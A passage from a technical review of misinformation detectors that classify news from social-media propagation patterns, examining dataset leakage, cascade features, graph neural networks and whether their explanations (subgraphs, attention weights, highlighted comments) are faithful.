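A classifier using two propagation features outperformed every existing detector on Twitter15 and Twitter16, but did no better than guessing on PHEME. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several sources, some of which supplied posts with only one label. In Twitter16, one source supplied only posts labelled true, whose interactions spanned 185 hours on average, compared with 567 hours for posts from Snopes. PHEME has a single source. The classifier was therefore probably using the time span to identify a post's source. FakeNewsNet also takes its fake and real stories from different places. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*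 (2024), a wider audit, also found extreme problems with time information in Twitter15 and Twitter16, although time predicted little in most of the other collections it examined.

The random split into training and test stories may hide similar weaknesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, trained detectors that learn from social networks on FakeNewsNet's earlier stories and tested them on later ones. F1 fell by up to 8.6 points compared with the usual split. They did not test hand-built features, whose F1 might fall by more or less.

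Shu and colleagues repeated their test using only what happened in the first 12 to 96 hours after a story appeared, and report that the features still performed well. This counts against the suspicion about lifespan, because a lifespan of several years cannot have influenced those results. Differences between publishers could still have influenced them, because E! Online's audience would behave in its usual way in the first 12 hours too.

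A simple check would be to compare fake and real stories from the same year and, where possible, the same publisher, counting only posts from the first month. If fake stories still had shorter lifespans, the feature would be a much better reason for the verdict.

### Reasons that people can no longer check

Recounting reposts requires the sharing record, which is disappearing for FakeNewsNet. Twitter's rules did not allow the researchers to publish the posts themselves, so they released post IDs and a program that downloads the posts again. Posts that users or the platform have deleted are missing from the new copy.

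*Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) could find posts for 392 of the 432 fake political stories but only 407 of the 622 real ones. *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) obtained lower scores than those published earlier, partly because some posts and reposts could no longer be retrieved and the propagation networks could not be rebuilt. Someone who recounts today may get a different lifespan from the one an explanation cited, because the last reply is no longer available.

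Researchers still use FakeNewsNet, but the number of stories varies between papers. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) tests detectors on 741 political and 12,252 celebrity stories, while Kim and colleagues used 597 and 8,763, and Shu and colleagues used 628 and 10,629. Accuracies from different papers therefore describe different sets of stories.

### Where researchers have reused named features

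*Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (2024), a survey, describes a study that applied structural, temporal, linguistic and engagement features to medical content online. A random forest again did best. The features can be recalculated for another subject, but this does not show whether each one's association with false stories keeps the same direction.

Other recent work uses named features to explain predictions about spread itself. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) calculates structural virality and other features for Reddit cascades, and uses SHAP to find which ones drive predictions of virality. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) ranks accounts by their potential to spread misinformation, and uses SHAP to divide each account's score among named types of behaviour.

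*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) predicts how far a cascade will grow, so that people can decide what to check first. One of its features, depth entropy, measures how evenly a cascade's posts are spread over its levels. If *p*ₖ is the fraction of posts at depth *k*, the entropy is −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ. With natural logarithms, a star of 401 posts scores about 0.02, because nearly every post is at depth one, and a cascade with equal numbers at three depths scores 1.10. The experiment uses 1,774 cascades from 295 claims and puts all cascades of a claim in either the training set or the test set, so the model cannot gain by recognising claims from training.

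Named features make better reasons for predictions about a cascade's growth than for verdicts on whether a story is true. For example, the fact that the posts already reach five levels is direct evidence about whether a cascade will grow. But it is linked to the truth of a story, such as one claiming that the mayor sold the reservoir, only by a statistical association that may change from one dataset to another.

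Toussaint still dealt with whether stories were true, but ranked posts instead of giving verdicts, so that fact-checkers could start with the most suspicious ones. The classifier used no text and judged one cascade at a time, because nobody can reliably collect every post about a story. On FakeNewsNet, a random forest with hand-built features reached an AUC of 79 per cent, which is the chance that it ranks a random fake cascade above a random real one. A graph neural network, which learns its own features from the cascade, reached 73 per cent.

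Toussaint then applied the random forest to 228 cascades from MuMiN, a multilingual collection with more varied topics. Of the 50 cascades it ranked most suspicious, 55 per cent were fake, compared with 40 per cent for a random order. That would save a fact-checker some time, but nearly half of those cascades were true, and each true one would have come with a readable reason for suspecting it.

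## Learned patterns of spread and the subgraphs offered as reasons

Named features such as depth and size reduce a cascade to a few numbers, and two different trees can share the same depth and size. A program can instead catalogue every small pattern in the tree and learn which ones are associated with false stories. This uses much more of the cascade, but nobody chose the patterns for their meaning, so a person has to interpret them afterwards.

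### Cascades with only their shape left

*A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020) asks whether the shape of a cascade can show whether a rumour is true. The cascades of true and false rumours look much more alike than those of a wedding invitation and a secret, which are easy to tell apart. Guests rarely forward the invitation, so it spreads as a star around the couple, while a secret that each person tells to one confidant spreads as a chain.

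The researchers used the Twitter cascades of Vosoughi and colleagues, which came without text, and removed the times and anything that could identify an account. The main experiments cover cascades of at least 600 accounts. The researchers kept all cascades of the same rumour together, in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier could not do better by recognising a rumour from the training data.

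They described each tree using the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a measure of similarity that compares how often each small pattern occurs in two graphs. Every account starts with a tag. In each round, the program gives the account a new tag that stands for its old tag and its neighbours' tags. After two rounds, a tag describes everything within two steps of the account.

In the six-account Eastmere tree from earlier, A reached B, C and D, B reached E, and E reached F. Suppose each account starts with the tag P if anybody reposted from it and L if nobody did, and that its only neighbours are the accounts that reposted from it.

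| Account | Start | Round one combines | New tag | Round two combines | New tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | P with L, L, P | T4 | T4 with T1, T1, T3 | T8 |
| B | P | P with P | T3 | T3 with T2 | T7 |
| E | P | P with L | T2 | T2 with T1 | T6 |
| C, D, F | L | L alone | T1 | T1 alone | T5 |

The features are the counts of each tag in each round. There are three L and three P at the start, three T1 and one each of T2, T3 and T4 after one round, and so on. Each count is the number of times one subtree occurs. T7, for example, stands for an account with a single reposter, who also had a single reposter, from whom nobody reposted.

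Rosenfeld and colleagues gave these counts to two classifiers, a logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They compared these with classifiers that used 32 named measurements, including size, depth, width and structural virality.

| Input | F1, logistic regression | F1, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 32 named measurements | little better than 0.16 | little better than 0.16 |
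| Subtree counts, accounts tagged by reposts within the cascade | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Subtree counts, accounts tagged by how many others they follow | 0.68 | 0.77 |

A classifier that labels every cascade "true" has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of true cascades. This equals the baseline of 0.16 when *p* is about 9 per cent. The F1 scores therefore measure how well a classifier picks out the few true rumours among large cascades that are mostly false.

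Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested measurements such as size and depth one at a time, but the test was weak because it labelled a cascade false if its value was below a threshold. False cascades in these data tend to be larger, so for size this rule is backwards and can hardly beat labelling everything "true". The classifiers that combined all 32 measurements did not have this flaw and still did poorly, so their results are better evidence that depth, breadth and size do not predict truth among large cascades.

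### Where the accuracy comes from

The large increase in the table, from 0.27 to 0.77, comes from changing the starting tag to the number of accounts a user follows, grouped into a few broad bins. This number describes the user, not the path the rumour took.

The researchers also varied the number of rounds. With no rounds, the features only count how many accounts fall into each bin and ignore the tree's structure. The boosted trees still scored 0.68, and two rounds raised this to 0.77. About 0.52 of the 0.61 gain over the baseline therefore comes from the mix of accounts, and 0.09 from their arrangement. Shape without the follow counts reached only 0.27, although the paper's subtitle describes a verdict "by Diffusion Pattern Alone".

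The mix of accounts may help a classifier because, as Vosoughi and colleagues found, people who spread false stories follow somewhat fewer others. The median number of followed accounts did not help a classifier by itself, but a cascade of 600 accounts or more is large enough to measure the whole distribution and detect small differences in it. The mix could also vary with a story's topic or year, and the experiment did not hold either constant.

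The researchers also did not match true and false cascades by size, although Juul and Ugander did so with the same data. The tag counts add up to the number of accounts, so a classifier can recover the size from them. The 32 named measurements included size and helped very little, so size alone cannot explain a score of 0.77. It might explain part of the modest gain from shape (0.16 to 0.27).

The subtrees also depend on cascade reconstruction. The counts for the six Eastmere accounts change with each of the three methods described earlier:

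| Subtree | Platform's star | Time-inferred | Most recent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account from which nobody reposted | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Account with one reposter, from whom nobody reposted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chain of three ending in an account from which nobody reposted | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues inferred their trees from timing, and DeVerna and colleagues found little agreement between reconstruction methods for cascades this large. This does not affect the score of 0.68, which was computed without links.

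### "This subtree occurs 14 times"

An explanation from this classifier might be that a certain subtree occurs 14 times in the Eastmere cascade. A reader with the reconstructed tree and the follow counts could check the number, but would not know whether 14 is high for a cascade of 401 accounts or why such a subtree should be associated with falsehood. A boosted-tree classifier also combines many counts, so the effect of one subtree's count depends on the others.

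Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to find the important subtrees by training linear models that could use only a few features. Different random splits of the data gave models with similar accuracy that relied on very different subtrees. In many cases, the models selected features from round zero, which are not subtrees. An explanation that changes with the random split is a poor reason for a verdict, even if it is faithful to one model.

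The simplest feature could still give a readable reason, such as "The accounts sharing this story follow fewer others than usual." Anyone can understand and check this, though it describes the audience and would need the same tests for topic and year.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a crowd's combined choices carry a signal about truth that no individual user is aware of. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. It treats sharing as gossip, which people do for social reasons and not to establish what is true, and so predicts that true and false stories spread by similar mechanisms. On that view, the signal reflects how striking a story is or who enjoys it, so a striking true story would produce the same signal as a striking false one.

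### Named measurements of an article's whole network

In *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information*, Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020) also ignored text and identities but used measurements that are easy to interpret. They built a network for each article from the users who tweeted its link, and drew an arrow between two users whenever one reposted, quoted, mentioned or replied to the other. The dataset has 6,978 articles from mainstream outlets and 5,775 from outlets known for misleading material, each with at least 50 tweets.

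Seven measurements describe each network:

- the number of separate pieces, which is roughly the number of cascades
- the size of the largest piece
- the diameter of that piece, meaning the longest of the shortest paths between its accounts
- the number of groups in which arrows lead from every account to every other (an account can be a group of one)
- the size of the largest such group
- the clustering coefficient, which is higher when accounts linked to the same user are also linked to each other
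- the main core number, the largest *k* for which some group exists whose members each have at least *k* links inside it

When the networks were divided into bands by size, a rough form of size matching, a logistic regression had an F1 of 0.65 for networks with fewer than 100 accounts, 0.74 for those with 100 to 999, and 0.85 for larger ones, although the top band had only 431 networks.

Unlike a subtree count, these results can be put in words a reader could understand, such as "the people sharing this article mostly reply to and repost each other". In networks of more than 100 accounts, people sharing misleading articles interacted more with one another and formed tighter groups than those sharing mainstream articles. Mainstream articles had many more separate cascades, which Pierri and colleagues attribute to their larger audiences.

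Misleading articles also had networks of larger diameter, at least below 1,000 accounts. The researchers compare this to the deeper cascades of false rumours in the main Twitter study, but diameter and cascade depth measure different things. Twitter's records link every repost directly to the original post, so a longer path in these networks has to come from replies, quotes, mentions or people who reposted several posts. Such a path shows conversation and overlapping audiences, but it doesn't show that the story passed from one person to the next.

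Articles are labelled by outlet, and the "misleading" class includes satire and clickbait, which may be entirely factual. The random split also put articles from the same outlets into both training and test data. Two checks suggest that the classifier did not just learn the habits of a few outlets. Leaving out either Breitbart, by far the largest source of right-leaning misleading articles, or its left-leaning counterpart made little difference. Classifiers trained only on left-leaning outlets, or only on right-leaning ones, also worked on the full set of sources.

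Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test small outlets that publish factual news. This gap matters for Eastmere because residents who follow a local paper probably know one another and reply to each other's posts, so a true report about the reservoir could spread like a misleading article shared within a close-knit community.

### How a graph neural network reads a cascade

A graph neural network works much like the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure, but with learned numbers instead of tags. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into three steps. The network first computes a message for every pair of linked nodes from the two nodes' current numbers. It then combines the messages arriving at each node, for example by averaging them. Finally, it calculates the node's new numbers from the combined message and the old numbers.

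After *k* rounds, a node has taken in information from every node within *k* steps (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). The order in which its neighbours are listed doesn't matter, and every node uses the same learned rule, so one trained network can process cascades of any size.

Suppose each of the six Eastmere accounts has a number, 1 if the account is less than a month old and 0 otherwise, and that B, E and F are new. In each round, each account's number becomes the average of its current number and the mean of its neighbours' numbers, counting links in both directions.

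| Account | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C and its only neighbour, A, are both old accounts, but C's number still rises to 0.08 because information about B reached A in the first round and C in the second. The network would then average the six numbers, which gives 0.50 here, and a final layer would turn this average into a probability that the story is fake.

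A real network keeps dozens of numbers for each account and learns how to combine them, so it is hard to say which account a verdict depends on. If the final layer gives C a large weight, the reason may be something about B.

### An early network for fake news

*Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (Monti, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of network to 1,084 fact-checked claims that had spread on Twitter in about 159,000 cascades. Each node is a tweet together with its author. A link joins two nodes if one author follows the other or if the story probably passed between them, which the researchers estimated from tweet times and follower lists. Two rounds of message passing give each node 64 numbers. The network averages these across nodes and passes the result through two fully connected layers to produce a verdict.

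Monti and colleagues hoped that learned patterns would improve on hand-built features, which they considered arbitrary and too general. Their network's AUC was 92.7 per cent when it had all of an article's cascades and 88.3 per cent for single cascades of at least six tweets. Learned patterns do not always do better, since hand-built features beat a graph neural network in Toussaint's later ranking test.

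They then removed groups of inputs to find out which mattered most. User profiles and the features of the social network and the story's spread were the most important, and together achieved close to 90 per cent. For single cascades, removing the tweets' words improved the result by 4 per cent. The researchers think the model had been memorising articles, because 15 of the 930 articles in that experiment accounted for a fifth of the cascades.

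They also plotted the numbers that the last round gives each user. Users who had mostly shared true stories formed separate clusters from those who had mostly shared fake ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the network learns useful features. But they split the data by article, so the same users could appear in training and testing, and the network could have learned to recognise groups of people instead of patterns of spread.

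The system gave no reasons for its verdicts. Monti and colleagues left interpretability to future work and suggested that deliberate attacks on the network might show how it reaches decisions.

### Searching for the part that matters

Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer in the same year to explain any network of this type after training. It looks for a small piece of the graph, called a subgraph, that is enough for the network to give the same verdict. Let *G*ₛ be the subgraph, *X*ₛ the features of its nodes, and *Y* the verdict. The search tries to maximise

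MI(*Y*, (*G*ₛ, *X*ₛ)) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *G* = *G*ₛ, *X* = *X*ₛ)

where *G*ₛ may not exceed a chosen size. MI is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(*Y*) is fixed once the network is trained, so the search has only to minimise the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the network receives nothing but the subgraph.

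A subgraph that leads the network to assign a 90 per cent probability to the Eastmere story being real gives the same entropy as one that leads it to assign 90 per cent to the story being fake. For users who want to know why the network chose a particular label, Ying and colleagues therefore minimise −log P("fake" | subgraph) instead, which is low only when the subgraph supports the verdict.

The six-account tree has five links and so 32 possible subsets of links, but a cascade with 400 links has about 10¹²⁰, too many to try. GNNExplainer instead gives each link a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and multiplies the link by it. It runs the network on the masked graph and repeatedly adjusts the masks to raise the probability of the verdict. Extra terms penalise large explanations and push each mask towards 0 or 1. It then discards links with low values. It can learn a similar mask over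 the features, which might show that account age mattered but follower count did not.

The search is not guaranteed to find the best subgraph, and its result depends on the size penalty and the cut-off. Partly masked links, like half-deleted articles, are also unlike anything in the training data.

### Two tests of a subgraph

Researchers check such explanations with fidelity tests, which are a form of the erasure test for faithfulness. One test removes the subgraph and measures how far the probability of the verdict falls. The other keeps only the subgraph and does the same. If *G* is the whole cascade and *S* the explanation:

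- drop after removal = P(fake | *G*) − P(fake | *G* without *S*)
- drop after keeping only the explanation = P(fake | *G*) − P(fake | *S*)

A good explanation produces a large drop on the first measure and a small one on the second. Suppose the network gives the six-account cascade a 0.90 probability of being fake, and GNNExplainer returns the chain A–B–E–F. The numbers in this example are invented.

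| What the network receives | Probability of "fake" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cascade | 0.90 | |
| Only the chain A–B–E–F | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Only the links A–C and A–D | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The chain is sufficient for the verdict, since the network still classifies the story as fake when it receives nothing else. But the chain is not necessary, because the two remaining links produce nearly the same result. Telling a reader that the story was flagged because of the chain would therefore be misleading.

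*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes that GNNExplainer's objective captures only sufficiency. CF-GNNExplainer instead searches for a change to the graph that would flip the verdict, which is closer to necessity. Because GNNExplainer already optimises a version of the keep-only test, a good score on that test partly reflects its objective, so the removal test is the more independent check.

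Either test needs a comparison with random subgraphs of the same size, like the random passages that Shupta and colleagues deleted. If removing three random links lowered the probability by 0.07, the 0.08 drop from removing the chain would mean little. In a cascade, deleting the link between B and E also cuts F off from the original post. Researchers must then decide whether to keep F in the graph, and their choice may change the score.

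Ying and colleagues had a better check on artificial graphs, where they had planted the patterns that determined the labels. GNNExplainer found these patterns with up to 43 per cent higher accuracy than the alternatives. On real Reddit discussions, it picked out star-shaped structures, which the researchers found sensible. Nobody knows in advance which part of a real news cascade should matter, so explanations of real cascades have to be judged by fidelity tests.

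### RumorGuard's highlighted replies

*RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) describes a detector that works on a graph of a post and its replies and produces its explanation while it classifies. One part of the network, the rationale generator, gives each post a score between 0 and 1. A high score is supposed to mark the post as part of the "rationale", the small subset of posts that the verdict is based on.

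The design aims for a rationale that contains all the information in the graph that helps to predict the label, and for the rest of the graph to add nothing once the rationale is known. If training achieved both, the rationale would pass the two fidelity tests almost by definition.

Training serves these goals only indirectly. The program samples two rationales from the same graph and adjusts the network to give them similar numbers, and to make those numbers differ from the ones it gives to the rationales of other stories and to samples of low-scoring posts. It never compares the verdict on the rationale with the verdict on the whole graph.

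Posts outside the rationale can also affect the verdict, because the network multiplies each post's numbers by that post's score and then pools all the posts, including the many low-scoring ones. By that stage, each post's numbers also contain information from its neighbours and from the original post, as C's number contained information about B. A high score on a reply therefore does not prove that the reply's own words drove the verdict.

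Xia and Jia compared RumorGuard with other detectors on five collections, and it was the most accurate on all of them. Its accuracy ranged from 87 per cent on Weibo21, a set of Chinese posts, to 96 per cent on an older Weibo set. It scored 88 per cent on both Twitter15 and Twitter16, but with a random split between training and test data. Earlier detectors did far worse on these two collections in Wu and Hooi's test, which kept all posts about an event on the same side of the split.

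Removing either of the special training terms lowered accuracy by less than two points on four collections. On PolitiFact, which has only 314 stories here, it lowered accuracy by almost ten points. These results show that the terms help accuracy, but not that the scores are faithful.

Xia and Jia offer one picture as evidence of interpretability. In a false rumour sampled from Weibo21, replies 8, 9 and 10 have much higher scores than the rest, including the original post, and their content exposes the rumour as false. This is encouraging because a reader could use such replies as evidence. But a single case cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers did not rerun the network without the three replies or on those replies alone.

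### Repost counts as the explanation

*Exploring Content and Social Connections of Fake News* (Lourenço, Paes and Weyde, 2025) tested its explanations more thoroughly. The system it describes, mu2X, classifies tweets in English, Spanish and Portuguese from MuMiN, the multilingual collection that Toussaint also used. A graph neural network receives each tweet's text, its numbers of replies, quotes and reposts, and its links to other tweets and users. mu2X had an F1 of 0.97 with all the inputs and 0.95 with either the text or the graph features alone.

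mu2X explains verdicts with GraphLIME, a version of LIME for graphs. GraphLIME fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour on the nodes around a tweet and returns a list of the features that matter most there, not a subgraph. If the tweet's text is among those features, a separate method, Integrated Gradients, scores the individual words.

In one example, a tweet announces a coronavirus vaccine that cures patients within three hours, and the network classifies it as misinformation. GraphLIME returns two features, the number of reposts (26) and the number of replies (42). The researchers then looked at the users who had reposted or replied and found that they tended to have other tweets classified as misinformation. They interpret this for the reader as "Users who retweet tend to spread misinformation".

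That sentence goes well beyond GraphLIME's explanation, which named two counts without showing whether a higher count makes the verdict more or less likely. The information about users' other tweets came from the researchers' inspection. The sentence may be true, but a moderator would have to repeat that inspection for every tweet.

Lourenço and colleagues simulated users to test whether the explanations are trustworthy. They marked a random 30 per cent of features as untrusted. If removing these features changed the network's verdict, the prediction counted as untrustworthy. A simulated user then had to guess from the explanation whether the prediction was trustworthy, using a simple linear approximation. This measures one aspect of faithfulness, since the correct answer comes from rerunning the network.

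The simulated users' F1 was about 0.8 in nearly every setting, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 70 per cent of predictions were trustworthy, a user who ignored the explanations and trusted every prediction would score 0.82. The full system's score also hardly changed between explanations with one feature (0.82) and with ten (0.81), as one would expect if the explanations contributed little.

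A second test added random numbers to the inputs as extra features, retrained the network, and counted how often the explanations included them. When there was little noise, explanations of the text-only classifier were the least likely to include it. Explanations of the graph-only classifier were less reliable, and those of the full system were in between. This is some evidence against the hope that propagation features give better reasons than text, although it comes from one dataset and one explanation method.

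### Communities that stay together

*Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* presents TIDE-MARK, which describes a cascade by the groups of users in it. The system divides a cascade into hourly snapshots, uses a graph neural network to give each user a list of numbers, and groups users with similar numbers. It then adjusts the groups to keep them stable from one snapshot to the next.

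The researchers measured the groups in 30 fake and 30 real cascades from each of three collections. Modularity, which is high when most links fall inside groups, averaged 0.62 for fake PolitiFact stories and 0.55 for real ones. The groups in fake cascades also had fewer links to outsiders and changed less over time. Both differences also appeared in the GossipCop and ReCOVery collections.

Three simple classifiers that used these measurements, along with statistics on how many links users had, had AUCs of 75 to 83 per cent. Each collection has 60 cascades, so an accuracy of 79 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points.

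"The accounts sharing this story formed tight groups that lasted for hours" would be a readable reason and resembles what Pierri and colleagues found, but it is not purely about spread. The numbers that determine the groups are initially derived from the text of each user's tweets and their profile details, so a group may consist of people who write about the same things. The researchers nevertheless describe the approach as content-neutral.

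The study's design draws partly on Juul and Ugander's paper, although their size matching removed most of the difference in shape between true and false news. The study should have included a size-matched test because of that result and because modularity can vary with network size. It did sample cascades across a range of sizes, but separately for fake and real stories, which does not ensure that cascade sizes match between the two sets. It also cites Vosoughi and colleagues inconsistently, in one place for false news spreading through cohesive, persistent communities and in another for its spreading through ephemeral or loosely connected ones.

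The TIDE-MARK paper calls its system interpretable and supports this with pictures. One series uses five snapshots to show the growth of a PolitiFact cascade about the claim that the retailer Target would stop selling the Bible. Another follows one user, who changes groups once under the full system and erratically when the researchers switch off parts of it.

The researchers also deleted the five best-connected users from the most persistent group in each fake cascade, which shrank the largest connected part of the network by 21 per cent on average. This estimates how much the spread depends on those users. A fidelity test would have checked whether deleting them changed the classifier's verdict.

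### Turning a subgraph into a sentence

A reader is unlikely to see a subgraph or a list of masks. *GraphXAIN* (2024) describes how to turn GNNExplainer's output into prose. GPT-4o, a language model, receives the subgraph, the features' importance and values, and the network's prediction, then writes a narrative explaining the result. The researchers show at most seven nodes and seven features, citing a 1956 theory that people can hold about seven items in mind.

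This limit helps the reader, but seven accounts may not be enough to explain the network's verdict. If the Eastmere verdict depends on small contributions from 200 of the 401 accounts, no group of seven can reproduce it, and the narrative will describe only part of the evidence behind it. The fidelity tests would reveal this, because the probability of "fake" would fall sharply when the network received only the seven accounts.

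The language model also receives the prediction before it writes, so it could probably produce a sensible story about almost any seven accounts. Researchers could test this by giving it seven random accounts with the same verdict and asking readers whether they can tell the resulting narrative from the original.

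## Comments and accounts picked out by attention as reasons

Readers can understand a reply without the translation that a subgraph needs. If one of the sixty people who replied to the Eastmere post wrote "The land registry still lists the town as owner", a program could print that reply under the verdict. The program would first have to pick it out from the other 59. Several detectors choose replies using attention weights, which a network learns while it is learning to classify.

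### A weighted average of replies

A network that reads sixty replies has to reduce them to one vector before it can give a verdict. The plainest method is to average the sixty vectors, so that each reply counts for one sixtieth. With attention, the network instead gives each reply *j* a score *e*ⱼ and converts the scores to weights:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. Three replies with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses the weighted average Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ is the vector for reply *j*. No one labels which replies are important. Training adjusts the scoring rule only to improve the verdicts, so many researchers have read the weights as a record of which replies mattered.

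### How dEFEND ranks sentences and comments

dEFEND, the 2019 system mentioned in the first section, applies this idea to a news article and the comments about it on Twitter. A recurrent network reads each sentence of the article word by word in both directions, and attention over the words turns the sentence into a vector. A second recurrent network reads the sentence vectors in order, so each one also picks up information from its neighbours. The comments go through the first kind of network only, so each comment's vector depends on that comment's words and no others.

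The system then compares every comment with every sentence. If the columns of *S* are the sentence vectors and the columns of *C* are the comment vectors, the comparison produces an affinity matrix:

*F* = tanh(*C*ᵀ*WS*)

*W* is a table of learned numbers. *F* has a row for each comment and a column for each sentence, so an Eastmere article with 20 sentences and 60 comments would give 1,200 entries, each between −1 and 1. A high entry means that the comment and the sentence match in a way that training found useful. The affinities then feed into two further calculations, one for each side:

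*H*(comments) = tanh(*W*₁*C* + (*W*₂*S*)*F*ᵀ)

*H*(sentences) = tanh(*W*₂*S* + (*W*₁*C*)*F*)

The network turns each *H* into a row of scores, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A comment's score therefore depends on its own words and on the sentences it matches. The network takes a weighted average of the sentences and another of the comments, joins the two, and passes the result to a final layer that gives the probability that the story is fake. The explanation is a list of the sentences and comments with the highest weights.

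Shu and colleagues tested dEFEND on FakeNewsNet stories with at least three comments. Its accuracy, averaged over five random splits, was 90.4 per cent on PolitiFact (415 stories) and 80.8 per cent on GossipCop (5,816 stories). Always giving the more common label would score 65 per cent on PolitiFact and 62 per cent on GossipCop. The best rival using only comments scored 84.6 and 75.3 per cent, and the best using only the article scored 83.7 and 74.2 per cent, so combining the two sources seems to help. The 32 named propagation features did better than dEFEND on GossipCop (86.1 per cent) and worse on PolitiFact (84.3 per cent), though on a different selection of stories.

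### One story about Iran

The paper illustrates the explanations with a fake story in which an Iranian cleric alleges that the Obama administration gave US citizenship to 2,500 Iranians during nuclear negotiations. The figure shows four of the comments:

| Comment | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| The president has no power to grant citizenship, which would take an act of Congress | 0.0160 |
| Aren't graft and payoffs an offence, even for an ex-president? | 0.0086 |
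| "Walkaway from their" | 0.0080 |
| This is frightening, and where will it end? | 0.0051 |

Shu and colleagues point out that the irrelevant third comment has a lower weight than the second, which they consider explanatory. The difference is 0.0006, and they don't estimate how much the weights vary between training runs. A difference this small could easily disappear or reverse in another run.

The weights are also small. They add up to 1 and the highest is only 0.0160, so the story must have had at least 63 comments. The top five comments hold at most 8 per cent of the total weight, which leaves at least 92 per cent on comments that a reader of the explanation would never see. If the story had a hundred comments, the average weight would be 0.0100, and the comment about graft would be below it.

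The writer of that comment also assumes the story is true, since they ask whether Obama committed an offence by doing what the cleric alleged. The comment can still count as an explanation under the paper's definition, which is based on what users believe. Only the first comment gives a reason to doubt the claim.

### What the human test measured

Shu and colleagues paid crowd workers in the United States, who read the first 500 words of each article, to judge the comments for 50 fake stories. In the first task, three workers per story compared two lists of five comments and picked the better one. One list was chosen by dEFEND and the other by HPA-BLSTM, a rival attention model that reads only comments. The workers preferred dEFEND's list in 98 of 150 choices, and it won the majority vote for 32 of the 50 stories. If each story's result were a coin toss, one model or the other would win by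 at least that margin about one time in fifteen.

The second task gave clearer results. Workers rated each comment from 0 ("not explainable at all") to 4 ("highly explainable"), and the researchers used the ratings to calculate NDCG, which is 1 when the best-rated comments come first and lower when they come further down. dEFEND averaged 0.71 against its rival's 0.55 and scored higher on 38 of the 50 stories. On average, 67 per cent of dEFEND's top five comments counted as relevant, compared with 51 per cent of the rival's, so a typical dEFEND list still had one or two comments that explained little.

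These tests measure plausibility. The workers would have given the same ratings if someone had picked the same five comments by hand and attached them to a random verdict. Shu and colleagues did not run an erasure test, which would have compared the effect of deleting the top five comments with that of deleting five random ones.

The test also left out real stories, so it doesn't show what dEFEND displays when a story is true, or when it wrongly calls a true story fake. Those wrong verdicts matter more to a moderator, because dEFEND would still present five comments, and they might persuade the moderator that the story is fake.

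The researchers compared dEFEND's ranking of sentences with that of ClaimBuster, a program trained on election debates to find statements worth checking. The two rankings agreed well on PolitiFact stories, with a mean average precision above 0.8 when a neighbouring sentence also counted as a match. So the weights tend to fall on or near factual claims, which would help a fact-checker decide where to start, but the comparison doesn't show why the network called the story fake.

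### Accounts under suspicion

When people repost without writing anything, as most do, there are no comments to show. Lu and Li (2020) designed the detector *GCAN* for this situation. It takes the text of a tweet and the sequence of accounts that reposted it, and it highlights some of the words and accounts as its explanation.

GCAN describes each account with ten numbers, including its followers, the length of its self-description, the time since its first post, whether it has a verified badge, how soon it reposted, and its distance from the original poster. The main experiments use the first 40 accounts. One part of the network processes these accounts in order, three at a time. Because the real links between accounts are unknown, another part links every account to every other, with a strength that depends on how similar their ten numbers are. Attention then connects the words of the tweet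 with the accounts in both parts.

Lu and Li report accuracies of 87.7 per cent on 742 tweets from Twitter15 and 90.8 per cent on 412 from Twitter16. These figures are hard to reconcile with the published precision and recall, which imply accuracies of about 83 and 76 per cent, given that both collections are almost evenly divided between true and fake. Lu and Li also split the tweets into training and test sets at random, which Wu and Hooi's test showed inflates detectors' scores on these collections.

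Lu and Li present the explanations as case studies. For a fake tweet about a possible Ebola patient in Kansas City, the words with the most weight were "breaking" and "strict", and for a true tweet they were "confirmed" and "irrelevant". In another case, the accounts with high weights tended to be unverified and new, with short self-descriptions, and close to the original poster. Lu and Li call these the traits of suspicious users. They did not ask anybody to judge the explanations, and they did not check whether the verdict changed without the highlighted accounts.

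GCAN's design limits what such a highlight can mean. Each weight covers a group of three consecutive accounts, so it cannot single out one of them. The displayed weights also relate to only two of the five vectors that the final layer receives, so they can hardly explain the decision fully. Lu and Li leave out the weights from the similarity network because people could not easily interpret them, and a third route, which summarises the whole sequence, has no attention weights.

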